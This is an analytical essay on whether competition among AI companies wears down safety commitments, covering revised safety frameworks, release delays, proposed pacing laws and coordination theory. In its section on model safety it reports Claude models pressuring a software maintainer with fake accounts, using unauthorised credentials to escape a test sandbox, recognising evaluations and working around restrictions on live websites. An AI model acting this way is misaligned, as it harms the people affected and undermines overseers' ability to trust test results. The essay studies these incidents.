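*Moloch's Bargain* points to a problem with the argument that competition should make AI better because companies that treat customers badly lose them. The simulated buyers rewarded whatever appealed to them when they were choosing, and at that point they couldn't feel whether the watch case was silicone. Carlsmith's reply to the same argument is that markets serve people in proportion to the money they can spend. That reply matters most in a future where people have little money, whereas the problem in *Moloch's Bargain* arises even when customers can pay.

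A real buyer who receives the wrong case can return it, write a bad review and shop elsewhere, so the objection is strongest where customers come back and can judge what they got. It is weaker for voters, who may never find out that a campaign statement was false, and for people who read false posts for free.

It is weaker still when the harm falls on people who took no part in the sale. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Dario Amodei's account of the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping to make biological weapons. Amodei said the filters are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use this as a selling point against Anthropic. Biologists notice when an AI refuses a harmless question, but the people the filters might save from an epidemic have no reason to notice, and few of them choose AI models for laboratories.

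Competition for staff can instead encourage responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees who joined because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice afterward. He calls this a "race to the top". By his own account, it works best for the leading company, and staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

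El and Zou raise the possibility that AI assistants will do people's shopping. Sellers would then be writing for software, and a simulated audience would closely resemble the real one. Whether false claims about silicone could fool these assistants would depend on how well they checked, and their owners might find that hard to judge.

### Promises that companies loosened because of rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards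 at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause.

Competition plainly caused the clause, since it deals with nothing else. The clause only permits OpenAI to lower its safeguards and does not itself lower any. But it ties OpenAI's standards partly to those of its least careful rival. If that rival had no safeguards, almost any safeguards would count as more protective, and the limit would have to come from OpenAI's own judgment of the overall risk.

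Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had previously committed to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

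The policy attributes this change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told Time it made no sense to commit alone if "competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic also writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The company gave up the promise because it expected competition to force a choice between keeping it and falling behind, but it had not yet faced that choice.

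In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the strictest protections, such as security against the most capable foreign intelligence services, might also be impossible for one company to achieve. A company without rivals could wait until those protections existed. Competition makes waiting harder, so it was probably part of the reason even where Anthropic gives a technical one.

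Anthropic's policy still includes some promises that depend on what other developers do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. If it has strong evidence that all its closest competitors can make such a case, it will match or exceed their precautions. Neither promise applies in a tight race with a careless rival. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in. A revision in April 2026 clarified that the company may pause in other cases too.

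The new policy also adds requirements that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and acknowledge significant risks even if its rivals' models are just as dangerous. The old policy had some influence on competitors as well. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version in 2023.

Anthropic could easily restore the policy's old wording, since it published five versions between February and July 2026, but restoring trust would be harder. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. That gives a rival deciding whether to be careful less reason to rely on the next promise.

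### Changes that outsiders attribute to the race

Other changes look like effects of competition, but the companies give other explanations. The Decoder noted that shortly before OpenAI published its 2025 framework, the company was reported to have greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. In the framework, OpenAI says it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new round of training, and has built automated tests to keep up. It says experts still examine models in depth.

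Automation could shorten reviews without making them worse, and a small update may need less testing than a new model. Pressure to release quickly could also explain the shorter reviews, and the length of a review is not a measure of how many dangers it caught. OpenAI can review its next model for longer, but by then millions of people may already have used a model with a problem that a shorter review missed.

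The same framework moved the risk of mass persuasion out of OpenAI's system for severe dangers. Fortune described this as making mandatory disinformation testing voluntary. OpenAI did not mention rivals here. It said it would handle persuasion through other rules, including limits on political campaigning. Those rules had some effect, since OpenAI's system rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o mini on campaign messages. They found no comparable barrier to training models for sales or for attention on social media.

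In May 2025, the same month it activated stricter safeguards for some of its models, Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. According to the policy's changelog, the relevant dangers did not require that protection, partly because few employees could carry out such a theft. The timing could suggest that Anthropic was hurrying to release a model, but nothing in the changelog confirms this. Anthropic could widen the standard again, but that would not recover anything stolen in the meantime.

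*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints about Anthropic that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI published in October 2026. Calvin criticized the company for spending heavily on faster AI research and for commenting that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business but conceded that the company could have handled the comment better.

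In the same list, Calvin says that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, now "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks. This resembles Critch's stories, in which companies let software take over more decisions because their rivals do. Amodei counted it as ordinary business too. Whether people have lost control depends on how well they supervise the work. Anthropic plans to keep records of all its critical development activities and use AI to search them for warning signs, so AI would do some of the supervision as well. Staff could still take these tasks back, but a company that did so alone would expect to fall behind its rivals.

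The departures of safety staff in 2026 are weaker evidence about the effects of competition. In October, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, who accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. OpenAI says they broke rules on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns". David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it slows down when needed. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that neither company was acting responsibly. Pressure from rivals could explain all of these complaints, but so could bad management or a wish to avoid embarrassment.

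### What Anthropic has given up for safety

Amodei answered Calvin by citing nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. The clearest example is Anthropic's handling of Mythos, its most capable line of models. Constantin reports that the company had Mythos models in February 2026 but kept them from general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them. Amodei thought the delay had probably used up much of Anthropic's lead of several months.

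Holding back a model protects the public only until a rival catches up. By October, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Holding Mythos back still gave defenders four months to use it first.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company then went further and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was mainly meant to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and Amodei said that no security incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused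 the general release of new advanced models.

As a further restriction, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it in research on making later models more capable. The experiment will probably delay progress by less than two weeks, because researchers can go on using the previous model.

Competition did not simply force these decisions, and some of them went against competitive pressure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public show cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and $131 billion on hand. If every departure from the fastest course were fatal, as in Alexander's thought experiment, the company should instead be in serious trouble.

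But that money gives a company slack, and so does a lead of several months. A company short of cash and six months behind might decide differently. Mowshowitz also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human guidance, and that the company would not slow down alone. About a month later it postponed its training anyway, so Anthropic may have understated in the filing how much it was willing to do. The delays are voluntary, and Anthropic could end them at any time.

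Some safety work also serves a company's commercial interests. For example, protecting a model from theft keeps it from competitors as well as terrorists, so rivalry gives a developer an added reason to do it. The fourth premise of the competition argument, that some of the things people value reduce competitive strength, does not apply to such work.

Anthropic has also finished one safety project almost three months early. In February 2026 it set a goal that, by January 2027, it would be finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal on October 6 with an automated system. Anthropic chose the goal itself and was moderately confident of reaching it, so the result shows that safety research can move quickly during a race, but not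 that it is keeping up with the models.

### Have the models become safer?

The best evidence that models are becoming safer comes from tests of Claude models after one of them behaved badly. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In October, the institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that newer Claude models attacked less when it replayed the scenario.

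Anthropic's own tests suggest the same. Help Net Security reported in November, in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, that Anthropic had put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that should keep a program away from everything outside it. Mythos 5 used passwords, other credentials or files from outside in 39 percent of scenarios, while the later Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent.

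Competition may have helped bring about this improvement, because customers who let an AI work on their computers don't want it to use passwords it isn't authorized to use. Bad publicity and pressure from governments could also have helped. A later model could do worse, so every new model needs fresh tests.

A more serious doubt is whether the models behave as well outside tests. The newer models said more often that they were being tested. In December, the UK institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 percent of cases. A model that suspected a test in 96 percent of scenarios and never broke out in those, but broke out in 39 percent of the scenarios it took to be real, would break out in fewer than 2 percent overall. That is an extreme case, and nothing shows that Mythos 5.2 works this way. But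 a company that kept whichever version did best in tests could end up choosing one that was good at recognizing them.

Anthropic also became more careful about testing. In October it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The incidents prompted this change, not competition. It is unknown whether haste had led Anthropic to connect the tests to the internet. The suspension makes the tests less realistic and may make them easier for a model to recognize, and the company can lift it at any time.

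Some of the benefits come from the capabilities that companies are racing to build. Also in October, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after first fixing flaws it found. Such work used to take experts years, and verifying one operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years. Competition to build models better at programming and mathematics helped make this possible, though the same skills can help attackers find flaws. A proof remains valid until somebody changes the code it covers, so a company that later loosened its safety policy would not undo this work.

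## What could keep competition from wearing values away?

Anthropic can accept some delays because it has money and a lead of several months, but it could lose both. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi considers what might restrain competition for much longer. Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future could still turn out well. Assadi counts a compromise that leaves everyone half satisfied as chosen, along with competition that people set up on purpose, such as an election.

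### A change that nobody chose

Assadi's main historical example is farming. An acre of crops feeds more people than an acre of wild land, so farmers came to outnumber hunter-gatherers and tended to win when the two fought over territory. The hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. After thousands of years nearly everyone farmed, although early farmers were sicker and worse nourished than hunter-gatherers. The popular historian Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody decided on it. Stone Age people could not consult one another across continents or keep a worldwide agreement not to farm.

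People today seem to have more freedom to make choices that leave them less competitive. Many countries, for example, restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although Assadi thinks that loosening the rules would make them more competitive. But this freedom may be temporary, because Malthusian competition could return once economic growth ends. Technology also now changes too quickly for any way of running a country to stay the best long enough to displace the others. If technology levels off, the best way will have more time to do so.

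Assadi names three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future: a strong defensive advantage, strong coordination among many parties, and a world government. If all three are missing, Assadi argues, nothing can prevent it, so that

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

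Someone who gives each condition an even chance has to accept at least a 12.5 percent chance of an evolutionary future. To get below 1 percent, they would have to give each condition a chance of more than 78 percent. The result is a minimum because a world government, for example, might exist and still let competition run. (Assadi sets aside the chance that humanity dies out first.)

The formula is too pessimistic if competition can fade on its own, as it might if winning one round did not help anyone win the next. The formula is more useful for showing how confident an optimist has to be than for forecasting.

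### Being able to ignore competitors

A strong defensive advantage would make agreement unnecessary, because a group could live as it liked without losing its future to more ruthless neighbors. The sea once gave hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, this kind of protection. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers across the mainland but could not yet reach the islands. The protection ended when navigation improved, which the islanders could not control.

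Similar protection might return in tens of billions of years, when the expansion of the universe will have separated groups of galaxies so completely that none can affect another. Anyone who wanted to use this protection would have to compete hard until then and start living by their values afterward, and Assadi doubts that people would wait so long. Nobody knows whether space favors defenders in the meantime, though Carlsmith is startled by how often people tell him they are confident it does.

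In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed that people defend against gray goo by building "active shields", automated systems that would hunt down dangerous replicators much as white blood cells attack germs. The shields would have to cope with anything an intelligent enemy could design, so he suggested developing them by running both sides of an arms race in the laboratory.

A shield can destroy only a limited number of replicators at a time, so it has to be in place early. Suppose it can destroy a million in the time it takes their population to double. If 900,000 are loose, they double to 1.8 million, the shield destroys a million, and 800,000 remain. After three more doubling times, none are left. If 1.1 million are loose at the start, 1.2 million remain after one doubling time and more than 100 million after ten.

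The closest counterparts in AI are programs that repair software flaws before attackers find them and programs that watch other AI systems for bad behavior. In September 2026, Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If defenders had already fixed most of the flaws such a swarm relied on, it would have fewer computers to spread to. Using an AI to hunt down the swarm's copies would be riskier, because that AI would need access to a great many people's computers, and a fault in it could do as much damage as the swarm.

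Active shields also protect only against attack, so they would not help a careful company whose customers leave for a cheaper rival, or workers whom a machine can replace. Protection against that kind of loss would have to let people go on living as they wished after losing the competition. Secure savings or an income that did not depend on a job could do this, but both would rely on a government that might itself be competing with other governments.

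### Keeping an agreement without a ruler

Strong coordination would let competitors restrain one another without a common ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licenses and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots and moved along by one each day, so everybody got a turn at the good ones. The fishers enforced the rules themselves. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom used cases like this to show that people can protect a shared resource without selling it off or handing it to the state. Countries have sometimes restrained one another too, as when they limited the use of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer.

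Promises are harder to keep when the stakes are high and one side may grow stronger. Suppose two countries agree that one of them has a 60 percent chance of winning a war between them. They could divide what they are quarreling over 60 to 40 and avoid the war. But the larger share would make the favored country stronger, and it could then demand more.

Assadi discusses a proposal to have countries deposit money in advance and lose it if they cheat. This would work for the two labs whose race was a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab gained 21 by going fast instead of being careful, whatever its rival did. If going fast meant forfeiting a deposit of 25, being careful would be the better choice.

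A deposit helps only if somebody can tell who cheated. In 2015, a programming contest asked for software that looked sound to nuclear inspectors but secretly helped a country cheat on a disarmament treaty. The winning program changed how much of the data it compared, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could then have claimed credit for dismantling warheads it had kept.

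Some people expect advanced AIs to keep competition from wearing values away by showing one another their code. Assadi is skeptical, because an AI built like today's might understand its own code as poorly as people understand their own brains.

### Attempts to slow AI down in 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. The signers included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows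 for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

The government had already held up some models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. So a government can stop a release, although these restrictions applied to individual models and did not set a general pace for the industry.

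In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

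#### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei's November essay contains the most detailed plan for a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, lists its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release.
- The government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees, as supervisors do at some banks.
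- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- A model that passed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety could not go ahead.

Evaluators with an employee's access are most useful for checking compliance, because they might find out which model is helping with research. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with such evaluators.

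Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic's own experiment lasts only 14 days. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and rivals. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) modeled how AI might speed up its own development and tested the effect of making researchers wait before using a new AI. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two".

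The mathematician Olle Häggström is more scathing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that AI needs six more generations once it starts improving itself, so six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. He compares Anthropic to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 when the only safe choice is to stop.

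Amodei rejects a full stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He estimates that the leading American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. The four months that Gould and Bostock calculate would be shorter than that lead, but the year or two that Amodei hopes for would probably use it all up unless China slowed down too.

#### OpenAI's limits on intelligence

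On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Labs would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each limit, as Constantin (2026) also reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control an AI far beyond their understanding even if it shared their values.

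Such limits need a measure of intelligence. Pachocki suggested basing them partly on perplexity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower score is better. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the next three words of a text. The cube root of their product is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4, as if the model had been guessing among four equally likely words each time.

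Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. A lab that had reached the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and instead train it to complete longer tasks, so the model would keep becoming more capable without its score changing.

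#### Agreements between countries

On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signers included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

Separately, the United States and China announced in September a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After meeting President Xi in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

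| Step | What it commits anyone to | Who is missing | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Nothing, since it is a request | Governments and companies, since only individuals signed | No method yet, though the letter asks for tools |
| White House accord | Voluntary controls, audits and board oversight | Developers other than the six signers | Company monitoring and independent audits |
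| Amodei's proposed law | Nothing unless Congress passes it | Developers outside American jurisdiction | Embedded evaluators and mandatory testing |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Nothing until labs agree on them | Any lab that declines to join | Perplexity, perhaps with other measures, and evidence of safeguards |
| Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate" and alerts about serious incidents | The United States, China, Google and Meta | Outside testing, but with no deadlines or common risk limits |
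| US–China talks | A dialogue and a channel for incidents | All other countries | No published method |

None of these steps legally requires a lab to slow down. By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but none had become law. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to requiring a slowdown, because it would let the government restrict how fast capabilities grow. It is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is longer than the 6 to 12 months covered by Amodei's warning about a botnet.

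The labs can't simply make a binding agreement among themselves, either. Amodei points out that some useful forms of coordination raise legal difficulties and would need the government's support. A treaty with China might benefit both countries, as the model of a joint pause suggested, but it would also need inspections, since each country would want proof that the other was complying.

### Would the rules protect the companies that proposed them?

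Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that govern them in their own favor, often by making it harder for smaller rivals to compete.

Several details of the plan count against this charge. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and Lawfare notes that Amodei repeatedly argues for sparing smaller companies. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that following the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying to protect itself through regulation would normally want to block stricter state laws and be shielded from lawsuits if it complied.

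But the leaders could still benefit. The rules would start to apply to a company just as it became a serious rival, and if every company had to wait equally long between models, the leader would tend to stay ahead. A fixed limit on capability would instead let others catch up, because the leader would have to stop there. Whether the plan favors Anthropic therefore depends on details that Congress would have to settle.

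Dave Karpf, who supports regulation, raises a related worry in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for it to slow down, and he asks whether the industry should police itself at all. This is a stronger objection to the voluntary accord than to a law with outside testers. It also does little to help Sacks's case, because without a law the companies would keep setting their own rules.

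### One authority over everyone

A world government could forbid a harmful practice everywhere, while a national law applies only within a country's borders. No world government has ever existed. Human societies have grown from small bands to superpowers, which suggests that a world state might come next, but so far there have always been rival powers. A world government would also have to last, and even a million years would be only a tiny part of the time left to life on Earth.

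Countries might hand over power voluntarily. International bodies already influence governments by offering or withholding help. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, denies help with nuclear power to countries it finds trying to build bombs in violation of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But it can't use force against a country that defies it.

The alternative is conquest, which might become possible if one country's economy suddenly grew much faster than everyone else's. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1 percent to about 15. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 percent to 95. But Britain's economy grew about 17 times as much as the rest of the world's, and the same advantage would take a country from 15 percent to only about 76. Even a country with 95 percent might not be able to conquer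 rivals with nuclear weapons. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its bombs and artillery give it far more than a twentieth of the South's influence.

Like Bostrom, Alexander thought that only a singleton could keep competition from wearing values away, because any lesser ruler would still have rivals. In *Meditations on Moloch*, he proposed a superintelligent AI for the role, one that shared human values and could tend the universe like a gardener.

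Carlsmith also thinks the best futures would require a good deal of restraint on competition, since locust-like agents have no reason to accept a treaty. But he finds the powers this would take frightening. A ruler might have to ban certain kinds of minds, and limit population, new technology and travel to other stars. He compares this to the Greek myth of Cronus, who swallowed his children because a prophecy said one of them would overthrow him.

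A ruler with such powers could become a tyrant. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that a worldwide tyranny would be unusually stable, because its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with and it could stagnate without falling behind rivals. AI could make it even more stable. Human rulers die and their successors want different things, but an AI could preserve its goals exactly and restore an earlier version of itself if they began to drift.

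Central control could do harm even if the rulers weren't cruel. Carlsmith mentions guilds and monopolies, which keep newcomers out even when the newcomers are better, and warns that a locked-down world might stop learning. People who call for central control usually picture their favorite version of it, but they may get a much worse one. Central control might also fail to stop competition, because selection could continue among the government's departments, officials or AIs.

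### What happens to a system without rivals?

Hanson has a more basic objection to Alexander's gardener. Laws, firms and software tend to decay as they age, accumulating faults that nobody manages to remove. Hanson argues that competition at the largest scale has so far been the only reliable remedy, because healthier rivals replace systems that decay or destroy themselves. If a world government decayed in the same way, it would have no rival to replace it.

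Suppose a civilization has a 1 percent chance of collapsing in any century. A single one has about a 37 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years. If there are ten, and the survivors can rebuild the ones that fall, humanity is lost only if all ten collapse in the same century. If the collapses are independent, the chance of that is one in 100 billion billion per century. But a war, or a dangerous AI that one of them built in haste, could destroy all ten at once, and competition makes both more likely.

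Hanson also thinks Alexander exaggerates what competition destroys. Life on Earth has competed for about four billion years, and he believes most human lives, and most lives of animals with brains, have been worth living. He expects competition to keep changing what people value, and he can accept that. He would not consider it a terrible future if his descendants communicated only in text and most of them lost interest in music, and he certainly would not risk everything on a single all-powerful AI to prevent it. For problems that people have failed to solve together, he recommends trying solutions on a small scale, because a success makes it easier to persuade others to join.

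Small trials work best when a group can benefit from a reform before its neighbors adopt it. They are less useful in a race, where a lab that tries slowing down on its own may lose. The long record of competition that Hanson cites also includes the rise of farming, which left many people hungrier and sicker for thousands of years. Their lives may still have been worth living, but few would have chosen the change.

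A world authority could avoid some of the decay by doing very little. Gubrud's single security regime, for example, would have let countries keep their local laws, so they could still compete in most things and copy what worked. If the authority decayed, the countries could still replace it. But the authority would need enough power to stop any country from building forbidden weapons or AI, and that much power might also let it stop countries from replacing it.
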